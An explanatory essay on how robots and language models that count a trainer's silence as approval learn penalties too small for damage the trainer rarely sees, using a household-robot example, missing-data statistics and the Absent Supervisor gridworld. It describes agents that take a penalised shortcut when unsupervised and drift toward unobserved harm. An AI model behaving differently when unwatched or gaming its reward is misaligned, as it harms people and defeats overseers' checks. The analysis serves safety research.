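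The same thing would happen with a household robot. If it does a hundred harmless things for every scratch it leaves, treating silence as approval will be right nearly all the time and may well improve its average performance. It will still be wrong about the scratch, but that mistake would barely change the average score. The Pac-Man teachers could also see the whole board, so the experiment could not test whether silence means approval when a teacher can't see what happened.

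### Robots that check whether anyone is watching

An agent that knew when its trainer was away could at least avoid treating silence at those times as feedback. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) makes a robot's behaviour depend on whether a person is watching. Its method, attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), keeps one list of actions the person has seen and another of actions that have drawn more approvals than disapprovals. While someone is watching, the robot splits its choices evenly between unseen actions and approved ones. When nobody is watching, it chooses only approved actions, or uses ordinary policy shaping if it has none for its current situation.

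An action never goes on the approved list just because the trainer said nothing. In the house, the robot would try new routes while the trainer was there to object. Once the trainer left, it would return to a route the trainer had praised.

In simulation, a robot had to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table without knocking it off. When the simulated trainer paid attention for two stretches of ten episodes out of 100, AMPS earned 44% more total reward than ordinary policy shaping. The advantage fell to 26% when the trainer watched half the time and to 6% when they always watched. The researchers also tried the task with a real robot arm and analysed results from ten people. AMPS did better on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

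Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) note in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* that earlier methods interpret missing feedback the same way whether the teacher is absent or is watching and chooses not to respond. Their new version, Active AMPS, lets the robot ask for the teacher's attention when no action in its current situation has more approvals than disapprovals. The robot then waits a minimum time before asking again.

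In a simulated cup-sorting task, Active AMPS earned 11% more reward than a version that received attention at regular intervals, and it needed feedback on about 19 actions instead of 185. Twelve people then taught a real robot while copying out lists of words. On average, they copied 136 words and gave feedback on 3.0 actions with Active AMPS, compared with 77 words and 5.8 actions with AMPS, where they decided for themselves when to watch. There was no significant difference in how well the robot learned, although it took only twelve actions with each method.

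Both methods treat the trainer as either attentive or inattentive. In the AMPS experiments, the researchers set the periods of attention in advance. In the later study, participants wore a red jacket, and the robot counted them as attentive if an overhead camera detected something red in front of the table. This shows that a person is present, but not that they noticed a particular effect or recognised it as damage.

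Suppose the trainer follows the robot into the back hall, watches the box, misses the scratch and presses "Good". AMPS puts the boards on the approved list, so the robot will favour them when nobody is there. Active AMPS also stops requesting attention in that situation, because it requires only one net approval.

### When a user moves on to the next request

The same question arises with language models, because a user may read an answer and ask for something else without commenting on it. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, count this as a good sign. In their experiment, a person described abstract shapes over several turns, and a model had to pick them out from a set of ten. Afterwards, the original version of the model classified the feedback in the person's follow-up messages. Its instructions listed simply moving on to the next stage as a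 sign of positive feedback, along with words such as "good" and "yes". They also included a reminder to lean towards "negative" if a message sounded neutral.

The best-performing system trained only on actions that had received positive feedback. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. When the researchers redeployed the untrained model at the end, it succeeded 33% of the time, so the improvement did not come from people learning to give better descriptions.

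Moving on is good evidence in this game because all four premises tend to hold: the speaker is following the game, can see which shapes the model has selected, knows which ones are right, and has good reason to object to a wrong one. Chen and colleagues also checked their classifier against human judgments of whether the speaker was satisfied, and a satisfied speaker in this game is usually correct. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a model to individual users, likewise treats the user's subjective satisfaction as the hidden variable behind follow-up messages, but a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

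Researchers who work with ordinary conversations have mostly stopped counting a new request as approval. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) does not class such a request as feedback. It also reports that explicit praise was rare and sometimes rewarded the wrong thing, such as complying with requests the model should have refused. Training a model towards answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints could make it worse.

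Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and sort them into corrections that any good answer would need, optional refinements, and parts that give no reliable direction. A separate request, such as one for an unrelated poem, goes in the third group, so the model does not treat it as support for its previous answer. *WildReward* (2026) instructs labellers to class "Okay, next question" as neutral but lets them raise or lower the rating after checking the answer, since they might catch an error that the user missed.

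Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels. They compare how probable the model finds each word of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message:

A = log [P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation)].

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. When a user responded to a draft email with an unrelated request for 27 × 4, A was close to zero throughout the draft. Unrelated messages occasionally produced slightly positive values, so silence can still act as weak approval even if nobody designed the training that way. Conversations that end after one answer have no next message, and the researchers left them out of training.

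Agents that act on a computer can learn from more than the user's next message. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) also trains on the tool output, terminal output or screen that follows an action. This evidence could in principle show damage that the user never mentions.

The figures suggest that silence is weak evidence of approval in ordinary chats. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of these the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. A common pattern was a confident wrong answer that the user accepted. When the researchers gave 2,000 of the prompts to newer models, failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the annotator still classed most of the remaining failures as invisible. No user saw the newer answers, so this last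 finding is an estimate.

Many conversations consisted of a single request, and some of these users probably noticed a bad answer and left without comment. Among conversations with more than one turn, the share of invisible failures was 50%. All of the invisible failures were failures at the task the user had asked for, not side effects. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often have the expertise to spot a mistake.

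## How missing disapproval distorts the learned penalty

When the trainer misses a scratch and the robot records their silence as acceptance, the training data contain a zero where a 10 belongs. The frequency of these zeros depends on the witness probability, w, so one can calculate their effect on the learned penalty.

### The size of the error

Suppose an action does damage with probability d each time the robot takes it. The trainer disapproves whenever they witness the damage and never disapproves otherwise. The robot records every trip without a disapproval as approved. A disapproval therefore requires damage that the trainer also witnesses, so

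P(disapproval) = w × d.

The robot records the fixed penalty k for each disapproval and zero for every other trip. A regression that minimises squared error predicts the average of these records, which with enough data comes to

learned penalty = k × w × d.

If k matches the severity of the damage, the true average penalty is k × d, so the learned penalty is w times the true one. Since w is at most 1, any error makes the damage look milder than it is.

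Suppose the trainer in the house with three routes now looks into the back hall even less often, so w for the boards there falls from 0.09 to 0.05. The robot makes 200 trips over each damaging floor, and every trip does damage (d = 1).

| | Living-room rug | Varnished boards |
|---|---|---|
| Witness probability | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Expected disapprovals in 200 trips | 180 | 10 |
| Trips recorded as harmless | 20 | 190 |
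| Penalty learned by regression | 9 | 0.5 |
| Penalty learned by a majority classifier | 10 | 0 |
| True penalty | 10 | 10 |

The regression estimates a penalty for the rug 18 times that for the boards, although both floors take equal damage, so the boards now appear to be the lowest-penalty route through the house.

The classifier row applies to later versions of the method, in which Anand and colleagues predict a category of damage instead of an average penalty. If the model picks the most common label, it gets the rug exactly right but the boards completely wrong. The predicted label changes where w × d equals one half. A designer who tested this classifier only in the living room would find no error.

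Trainers also fail to object to some of the damage they witness, which lowers the learned penalty further. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants who checked labels proposed by an AI system showed a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. If a trainer objects to a fraction r of the damage they witness, the learned penalty becomes k × w × r × d.

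In the chatbot conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, users gave no sign of trouble in 79% of failures. A system that recorded silence as success in those conversations would, on average, learn about a fifth of the correct penalty. The fraction could well be smaller for side effects.

### Why more trips do not help

The estimate of 0.5 for the boards has a standard error of about 0.15 after 200 trips and about 0.015 after 20,000. More data of the same kind make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the true value.

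Random mistakes would do less harm than missing disapprovals. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a paper about errors in human and AI feedback, cites evidence that reward models cope with random label flips at rates below 30–40%. The house example shows why this is plausible. If 30% of all labels flipped at random, the rug and the boards would each average 7 and the harmless tiles would average 3, so the damaging floors would still look worse. Missing disapprovals flip labels in only one direction, and far more often on the boards than on the rug. *Aligning to Illusions* warns that the problem may be worse than random noise suggests.

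The usual checks on a model don't expose the error either. Saisubramanian and colleagues choose the settings of their random forest by three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the data and measuring squared error on the remaining third. This works in their simulations because a program looked up the true penalties. With a real trainer, the remaining third would contain the same false zeros as the rest. On the boards, a prediction of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 4.75, while the true penalty of 10 has one of 95, so cross-validation favours the wrong answer. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a similar problem in reward models. Corrupted feedback changed how far apart the model scored two answers, but not how often it preferred the "right" one, which is the standard measure.

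Letting the robot choose its questions may make matters worse. The method of Anand and colleagues directs more questions to groups of states where feedback has contradicted the model. When feedback is based on what the trainer witnessed, floor damage the trainer never sees produces no contradictions. The group of states involving that floor then gets the minimum of one question per round, and the rest go to groups where the trainer is already objecting.

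### Data that are missing because of what they would show

Statisticians have studied this kind of error for decades. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows that an analyst using Bayesian or likelihood-based methods can ignore the process that causes data to go missing if the data are *missing at random* and the parameters of that process are distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. Missing at random means that the chance of a value being missing may depend on the recorded data, but not on the missing value itself.

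If the robot's microphone failed more often on tiles than on carpet, the lost judgments would be missing at random, because the robot records which floor it was on. But a silent trainer speaks only when there is damage, so whether they give a judgment depends on what that judgment would be. The absent judgments are then *missing not at random*, and ignoring why they are missing gives wrong answers.

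Throwing away the silent trips would not help the robot. Only disapprovals would remain, and their average is 10 for any floor with at least one, including a floor that the robot damages once in a hundred crossings. The robot would have no estimate for the tiles, which have no disapprovals.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* is the branch of machine learning that deals with data like this, where some examples have a positive label and the rest have none. Here "positive" means damaging, a disapproval is a label, and a silent trip is an unlabelled example. An example may lack a label because it is negative, or because it is positive and nobody labelled it. In their survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of medical records, where a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. A robot that treats silence as approval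 assumes that all unlabelled examples are negative. Bekker and Davis call this the simplest and most naive assumption and note that it "obviously does not hold", but add that people often use it anyway because it lets them apply standard methods.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found a simple repair for one special case. They assumed that every positive example has the same chance, c, of getting a label. The probability of a label is then the probability of being positive multiplied by c, so

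P(positive) = P(labelled) / c.

A classifier trained on the raw labels can be corrected simply by dividing its predicted probabilities by c, the fraction of positives that have labels, or equivalently by lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c. In a test with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, where a fifth of the positives had labels, Elkan and Noto used only 20 labelled examples to estimate c as 0.193, compared with the true value of 0.2.

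In the house, this repair fails because the chance of a disapproval differs between floors. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the predicted labelling rate over the labelled examples. Here those are the robot's 190 disapprovals, 180 of which come from the rug, so the average is (180 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.05) / 190, or about 0.86. Dividing the learned penalties by this gives 10.5 for the rug and 0.6 for the boards. No other constant would correct both penalties, because dividing them by the same number leaves the rug's 18 times as large as the boards'.

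Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, therefore let the chance of a label depend on an example's features. They call this chance the *propensity score*:

e(x) = P(labelled | positive, features x).

If a trainer objects to all the damage they witness, e(x) is the probability that they witness it. Bekker and colleagues give the example of a patient whose chance of being diagnosed depends on symptom severity and socio-economic status. They also point out that all positive-unlabelled data are missing not at random in Rubin's scheme, because only positive examples can be labelled.

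If w rose with the probability of damage, the robot would underestimate penalties but still rank them correctly. Bekker and Davis describe data with a similar pattern, in which positive examples are less likely to be labeled the more they resemble negative ones, as when a disease with few symptoms goes undiagnosed. The wall in the house breaks this pattern, because both floors suffer damage on every trip and the trainer's view of them doesn't depend on how certain the damage is.

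### Noticeability bias

Because the robot observes only the product w × d, a feature that affects what the trainer notices has the same influence on the learned penalty as a feature that affects how often damage occurs. This produces a *noticeability bias*, which tilts the penalty towards side effects with a high witness probability, whatever their true harm.

Suppose the rug has a cream border and a dark centre, and dirt harms both equally. The trainer notices dirt on the cream wool nine times in ten and on the dark wool two times in ten. If colour is one of the robot's features, the forest learns a penalty of 9 for the border and 2 for the centre. The same data could come from a home where dirt does less harm to dark wool.

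The bias can reverse the order of two harms. Suppose the robot sometimes knocks over a metal bin, which dents the skirting board. The dent has a true penalty of 5, but the crash is loud, so w is 0.9. Scratching the hall boards has a true penalty of 10 and a w of 0.05. Even if the trainer perfectly rated the severity of everything they witnessed, the learned penalties would be 4.5 for the dent and 0.5 for the scratch. With a fixed k of 10 for every disapproval, they would be 9 and 0.5.

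The same mistake can also affect the model's predictions for harmless actions. If nearly every loud event in the training data received disapproval, the forest may treat noise as a sign of harm and predict a high penalty for rolling an empty bin over the tiles. If asked, the trainer could correct this error by explicitly approving the action, since noisy harmless actions are easy to notice, but nothing comparable corrects the error about quiet damage.

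Saisubramanian and colleagues ran experiments with a lenient trainer, which is the closest anyone has come to testing a trainer who doesn't see some side effects. But a lenient trainer leaves the least harmful effects out of the data, while one with a limited view can miss the worst.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall preference scores for language model outputs under-represented factual errors and inconsistency. In experiments that varied how assertive the outputs were, assertiveness distorted people's judgments of errors. People also preferred the more assertive outputs, and preliminary evidence suggested that training on such preferences makes models more assertive. People notice tone at once but usually have to do some checking to notice a factual error. The study examined flaws in the answers themselves, so it supports the general mechanism but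 doesn't show how it works for side effects.

### Whether generalisation fills the gap

The forest is meant to extend the trainer's judgments to places the trainer hasn't commented on, so the robot may not need a disapproval for every kind of damage in every room. Whether the forest can do this depends on which features the seen and unseen damage share.

Suppose the same varnished boards also run along one side of the living room, where w is 0.9. The robot's features include floor type but not location, as in the original box-pushing test. After 200 trips over the boards in each room, it has 180 disapprovals from the living room and 10 from the hall. The boards have the same features in both rooms, so the forest predicts the same penalty for both, 10 × 190 / 400 = 4.75.

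The hall's penalty has risen from 0.5 to 4.75, which supports the objection. But the living-room boards alone would have had a penalty of 9, and the hall trips that drew no disapproval have cut this nearly in half. A majority classifier does worse. Because only 47.5% of all trips drew disapproval, it labels varnish safe everywhere, including in the living room, where the trainer objected 180 times. Generalisation works well only if the robot excludes the hall trips that drew no disapproval from the data or rarely enters the hall during training. With 20 trips through the hall instead of 200, the shared penalty would be 8.2.

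Adding location to the features would undo the benefit. A designer might well add it, since the judgments about varnish look contradictory without it. The forest could then split the data by room and learn a penalty of 9 for one room and 0.5 for the other, which would fit the trainer's judgments better but reflect the actual damage less accurately.

In the original house, the only varnish is in the hall and the only rug is in the living room. The only feature the two floors share is that the robot is pushing a box, which is also true on the tiles. Disapprovals about the rug therefore don't raise the forest's penalty for varnish.

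Some methods for positive-unlabelled data would make this error worse. Bekker and Davis describe *two-step techniques*, which first look for "reliable negatives", the unlabelled examples that least resemble any labelled positive, and then train an ordinary classifier on those and the labelled positives. One version clusters all the examples and takes the clusters without any labelled positives as the reliable negatives. If the hall boards drew no disapprovals, this version could select them as reliable examples of harmless floor.

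### Dividing by the witness probability

If the designer knows w for each kind of damage, they can reverse the error with a separate division for each floor:

corrected penalty = learned penalty / w.

This gives 9 / 0.9 = 10 for the rug and 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 for the boards. Bekker and colleagues make the same correction by reweighting the data. A labelled example with propensity e stands for 1/e positive examples, all but one of them unlabelled. Each disapproval on the boards therefore counts as 20 damaging trips and cancels 19 trips recorded as harmless, so ten disapprovals count as 200 damaging trips and cancel all 190 false zeros. Bekker and colleagues prove that this weighting is unbiased when the propensity scores are correct for the positive examples. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how closely the trainer watches the tiles.

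The correction makes chance variation larger. With n trips and a disapproval rate of p = w × d, the standard error is

(k / w) × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which comes to about 0.24 for the rug and 3.1 for the boards. A single extra disapproval raises the corrected penalty by about 0.06 on the rug and by a whole point on the boards. To estimate the boards' penalty as precisely as the rug's, the robot would have to cross them about 34,000 times, scratching them each time. After a more realistic 20 trips, there is a 36% chance that the trainer has not objected once, and the corrected penalty is then still zero.

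Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate screening tests. Patients with a normal scan seldom have a biopsy, so many of the cancers the scan missed go undetected, and the scan appears to catch more than it does. This is *verification bias*, for which Begg and Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy, which found cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy, which found cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling the results up to all 500 patients gives about 67 of 117, or 57%. But if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77%, and with only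 one it would have been 87%. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, add that the correction's key assumption cannot hold if nobody with a normal scan has a biopsy. Doctors know which patients had no biopsy, but the robot has no record of which trips the trainer didn't see.

If the trainer can never see into the hall, w is zero and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. All 200 trips would pass without disapproval whether damage occurred on every trip or on none, so no calculation on these data can distinguish the two cases.

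An error in the designer's estimate of w causes an error in the penalty. If the designer uses an estimate ŵ, the penalty is k × d × w / ŵ. With a true w of 0.05, an estimate of 0.1 gives the boards a penalty of 5, and an estimate of 0.025 gives 20. If w halves as the trainer comes to trust the robot, the old estimate will yield half the correct penalty for new trips.

### When the witness probability is unknown

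Suppose the designer knows only that the trainer disapproved of 5% of the trips over the boards. The robot may scratch the boards on one trip in 20 and the trainer may notice every scratch, so the true average penalty is 0.5. Or the robot may scratch them on every trip and the trainer may notice only one scratch in 20, so the true average penalty is 10. If w is the probability that a trip scratches the boards and d is the probability that the trainer notices a scratch, every pair of values with w × d = 0.05 makes the observed data equally probable.

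In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) call estimation without a known propensity score an "ill-defined problem" for this reason. They note that a propensity of 1 everywhere, combined with a classifier that predicts the labelling rate, fits the data perfectly but is not the desired solution. In the house, a robot that records every silent trip as harmless is likewise assuming that the trainer witnesses everything.

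To get further, the designer needs an assumption from outside the data. The original method of Saisubramanian and colleagues already includes one, since it covers only side effects that an action causes every time. If the robot's features also capture everything that matters, d must be 0 or 1, so a 5% disapproval rate can only mean that the damage happens every time and the trainer seldom sees it. The robot could then give the full penalty to any floor that has received even one disapproval, instead of averaging.

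This rule would correct the penalty for the boards without anyone estimating w, but it fails if the trainer objects by mistake. If the trainer wrongly disapproved of 1% of harmless trips, 200 trips over the tiles would have an 87% chance of drawing at least one disapproval, and the robot would then treat the only safe route as damaging. The rule also wouldn't help with a floor where w is zero.

The designer could instead assume that w depends on fewer features than damage does. For instance, w might depend only on the room, and damage only on the type of floor. If both rooms have varnished floors, the damage is the same in each, so the ratio of their disapproval rates shows how much less the trainer sees in the hall. To turn this ratio into values of w, the designer also needs something in each room that is certain to be damage. Bekker and Davis use the example of web pages with a "buy" button,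 which are always commercial. In a house, the designer might use broken crockery, since the share of breakages that draw disapproval gives w for that room. But a breaking plate makes far more noise than a scratch, so the trainer may hear every breakage in the hall and see almost none of the scratches. In that case, w also depends on the kind of damage, and the assumption fails.

Bekker and Davis's algorithm, SAR-EM, estimates both unknowns together. It starts with a guess at each and calculates the chance that a silent trip did damage:

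P(damage | silence) = d(1 − w) / (1 − wd).

With guesses of d = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the probability that a silent trip was damaging is about 47%. The algorithm counts each silent trip as that fraction of a damaging trip, re-estimates d and w from the result, and repeats until the estimates settle. To keep the estimate of w from drifting towards the useless answer of 1, Bekker and Davis reduce it slightly in each round.

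Methods of this kind help on standard data sets. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for biased labelling improved their classifiers even when they didn't know how the labelling worked. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, also estimate the two unknowns together, and their method did as well as or better than earlier ones on 20 data sets. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* takes another approach based on a new assumption about the labelling. All of these methods assume something about how positive examples get their labels, and a designer would have to justify that assumption for a particular trainer in a particular house.

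### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured this bias directly in side-effect learning. Measuring it would require training the same agent twice, once with a trainer who sees everything and once with a trainer who sees only part of the environment, and comparing the learned penalties. The existing simulations would need little change, since the program that stands in for the trainer could withhold disapproval for each kind of damage with probability 1 − w.

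The published experiments vary factors other than what the trainer witnesses. Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped how often each feedback format collected data from each part of the environment, which shows where the agent asks for feedback but not what the trainer misses. Anand and colleagues kept the chance of a reply constant, which they call a "pragmatic stance" because accurate figures for each state could be hard to obtain. The closest theoretical work, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), analyses feedback from people who judge a system from partial observations, by modelling what they believe happened.

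The formula k × w × d follows from recording silence as zero and averaging, so it doesn't depend on such an experiment. But nobody has established how low w is for real trainers and ordinary household damage, or how much of the gap a model with dozens of features would close.

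## How damage moves to where the trainer does not look

An error in a learned penalty does harm only if it changes what the robot does, as it does in the house with three routes. The trainer witnesses 90% of the damage to the rug and 5% of the damage to the boards, so the robot learns a penalty of 9 for crossing the rug and 0.5 for crossing the boards. It adds these penalties to each route's number of steps and picks the route with the lowest total.

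| Route | Steps | Learned penalty | Apparent cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-room rug | 5 | 9 | 14 | 15 |
| Varnished boards, back hall | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 18 |
| Tiled passage | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The trained robot takes the back hall, at a true cost of 18. The untrained robot crosses the rug, at a true cost of 15. Correct penalties would have lowered the true cost by 1, but this trainer's penalties raised it by 3.

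The robot can move damage to where the trainer doesn't look without intending to. It compares three totals, one of which is badly wrong. It has no model of the trainer and gets no reward for being unseen.

The trainer would probably conclude that the training had worked. In 100 trips, the trainer disapproves about 90 times when an untrained robot dirties the rug, but only about 5 times when the trained one scratches the boards. Each robot does 1,000 units of damage over those trips, and the trained one also takes 300 more steps.

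### Why uneven supervision is worse than poor supervision

A trainer who missed damage equally often on both floors would do less harm. If the trainer had a 0.3 probability of witnessing damage on either floor, the apparent penalty would be 8 for the rug and 11 for the boards, so the robot would stay on the rug, as it would without training. It prefers the boards only when the trainer's probability of witnessing damage is more than 0.3 higher on the rug than on the boards.

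Watching the rug more closely can therefore make things worse. Suppose the trainer sees 30% of the damage to the rug and 5% of the damage to the hall boards. To the trainer, the penalty appears to be 8 for the rug and 8.5 for the boards, so the robot keeps to the rug. If the trainer then moves their chair and sees 90% of the damage to the rug, the robot switches to the hall, and the true penalty rises from 15 to 18.

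The ranking method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, which permits some slack, can go wrong in the same way. With a slack of nine steps, the robot takes the tiles, because their penalty of 0 is still below the boards' 0.5. With a slack of at least three steps but less than nine, the tile route is too long, and the robot takes the boards because they have the lowest predicted penalty of the remaining routes. With correct penalties and the same slack, it would cross the rug, which does less harm overall. If the trainer never objects to the boards, or a majority classifier rounds their penalty down to zero, the boards tie with the tiles, and the robot takes the boards even with a slack of nine because they are faster.

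This arithmetic puts no limit on the loss. If each crossing did 100 units of damage to the boards instead of 10, and each disapproval recorded the full 100, the learned penalty would be 5. The estimated loss from taking the hall would be 13, and the robot would still take it, for a true loss of 108.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person's utility U is continuous and rises with each one. The possible states s are those that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so all the attributes draw on shared resources. Once those resources are fully used, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum.

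The robot pursues a *proxy* rather than U. The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's value until it gets as close as possible to the highest score. Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum.

Suppose the robot has maximized the proxy score, but an ignored attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly without reducing the score, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the score, so the robot could not have maximized it already.

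This alone doesn't establish that the person ends up worse off, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. The minimum might be tolerable, and the gains elsewhere might be worth it. Their main theorem adds two conditions. For any level of utility u, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one ignored attribute must also have a low enough minimum. The robot then eventually drives the person's utility to u or below, however low u is, wherever the world started and whichever attributes the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this guarantee holds only if the sets are compact.

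Among all possible states with utility of at least u, some state has the highest proxy score. Lowering an attribute the proxy ignores and raising one it counts would give a still higher score, but the resulting state must have utility below u. The robot's best attainable score therefore lies outside the set of states with utility of at least u, and a robot that approaches that score must leave the set.

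A small example shows the usual pattern. Suppose the robot has 12 spare minutes a day to divide between finishing early, taking care on the rug and taking care on the boards. The value of each use to the owner is the square root of the minutes spent on it, so each extra minute adds less value. The robot starts with 2 minutes on finishing early, 2 on the rug and 8 on the boards, for a total value of 5.66, but its learned objective ignores the boards. As it shifts time from the boards equally to the other two uses, the total rises to 6, when each use gets 4 minutes, and then falls to 4.90, when the boards get none.

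The starting point matters because care for the boards can't fall below zero minutes. If the robot had begun by finishing 12 minutes early, the total would have risen from 3.46 to 4.90, and the incomplete objective would have helped. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can include only two of these in the objective. In the simulation, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. The system eventually does net harm whichever pair they choose.

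### How well the theorem fits a trainer with a limited view

In the house, the attributes are speed and the condition of the rug and the boards. The robot's objective includes speed through the step count and the rug through the trainer's disapproval. It omits the boards because the trainer hardly ever sees the damage to them. Time is the shared resource, since the only route that spares both the rug and the boards is also the slowest.

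The theorem fits this example only loosely. In the theorem, an attribute is either in the objective or left out of it, but the boards have a small learned penalty of 0.5. The theorem therefore strictly applies only when the witness probability is zero. For the boards, we need the route calculation to show that a penalty of 0.5 is too small to protect them.

The theorem also concerns a robot that optimises without limit in a world that can keep getting worse. A household robot has only a few routes to choose from, and there is a limit to how scratched the boards can get, so the theorem gives no estimate of how much damage to expect in a real house.

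Finally, avoiding unseen damage does not always conflict with the robot's objective. If the robot could avoid marking the hall wallpaper without losing time, it would gain nothing by marking it, although without a penalty it would have no incentive to protect the wallpaper either.

### When a gap leaves old behaviour unchanged

The wallpaper example raises the objection that a missing penalty gives the robot no reason to do anything. On this view, if the trainer never comments on the boards, the robot should treat them as it did before training, and the approval it received elsewhere can only help.

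Before training, the robot stayed off the boards because the rug was quicker. The trainer's disapproval made the robot rate the rug lower, but barely changed how it rated the boards. The robot therefore switched to the boards, where the penalty had a gap.

The objection does hold if no unseen substitute has a lower apparent penalty. If the hall route took 15 steps, its apparent penalty would be 15.5, and the robot would choose between the rug and the tiles, tied at 14. Either is at least as good as what it did before. The objection also holds if the robot was already using the unseen route. If the hall route took 4 steps, the robot would have scratched the boards from the start and would continue to do so.

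Weak optimisation can have the same effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete objective can still help if it includes the attributes that currently give the person the most value per unit of resource, and if the robot makes only small changes and wastes nothing. In the 12-minute example, this is when the total rises from 5.66 to 6. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several works on reducing the risk from a wrong objective by limiting a system's optimisation power.

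A cautious robot also misses improvements, though. Suppose it leaves its usual route only if another looks at least 6 units better. It then rejects the hall, which looks 5.5 units better than the rug, and this does no harm. But with correct penalties, the tiles are only 1 unit better than the rug, so it would reject them too. The method of Saisubramanian and colleagues computes a whole new policy from the learned penalties, without requiring a minimum improvement to change routes.

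Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who regularly replaces the robot's objective as the world changes. This guarantees improvement until the attributes that matter most are equally valuable, provided the steps between updates are small enough. In their model, however, the person sees the full state of the world before each update. A trainer in the living room could not tell that the boards had become the most urgent problem.

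The remaining condition is that the unseen damage shares features with damage the trainer does see. The robot avoids the hall if its penalty for the boards exceeds 6, and disapprovals from elsewhere might raise the penalty that far. If the living room also had varnished boards, the shared penalty after 200 trips over each would be 4.75, as calculated earlier. That is below 6, so the robot would still use the hall. If the data included only 20 trips through the hall, the penalty would be 8.2 and the robot would stay out. Generalisation therefore protects the hall only if it raises the penalty enough to change the robot's choice.

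### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known experiment on an agent whose penalty depends on supervision. The paper describes small simulated environments built at DeepMind to test whether learning agents behave safely. Each environment has a visible reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers want.

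In the environment called Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A yellow tile lies on the short path, and a longer path goes around it. Each episode has a 50% chance of including a supervisor, and the agent can observe whether one is present. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only if the supervisor is there. The performance score subtracts the 30 points either way, because the designers want the agent to avoid the tile whether or not anyone is watching.

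Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, two algorithms that were recent at the time, for a million steps per run. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. This did not surprise the researchers, since neither algorithm could learn about a penalty it never received.

The supervisor's presence, like the type of floor in the house, is something the agent can observe that predicts whether it will be penalised for damage. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the totals. Without a supervisor, the short path earns 47 points but has a true score of 17, while the long path scores 41 on both measures. If the agent could not tell whether the supervisor was there, the short path would earn an average of (47 + 17) / 2 = 32 points, less than the long path's 41. A penalty that applies half the time is therefore large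 enough to deter the agent, but only if the agent cannot tell when it applies. Leike and colleagues suggest that a learned reward could extend the supervisor's wishes to unsupervised states if it generalised well enough.

The experiment is limited as evidence about human trainers because the researchers wrote the gap into the reward by hand and no person gave feedback. It shows what an agent does with such a gap, but not how often gaps arise or how wide they are.

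### Language models in the same environment

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these environments to text. Four language models with no training on the task took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.09 in visible reward and 13.39 in true score. But the prompts contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, and did not mention rewards or dangers, so these models are closer to the untrained robot on the rug than to one that a penalty has driven elsewhere.

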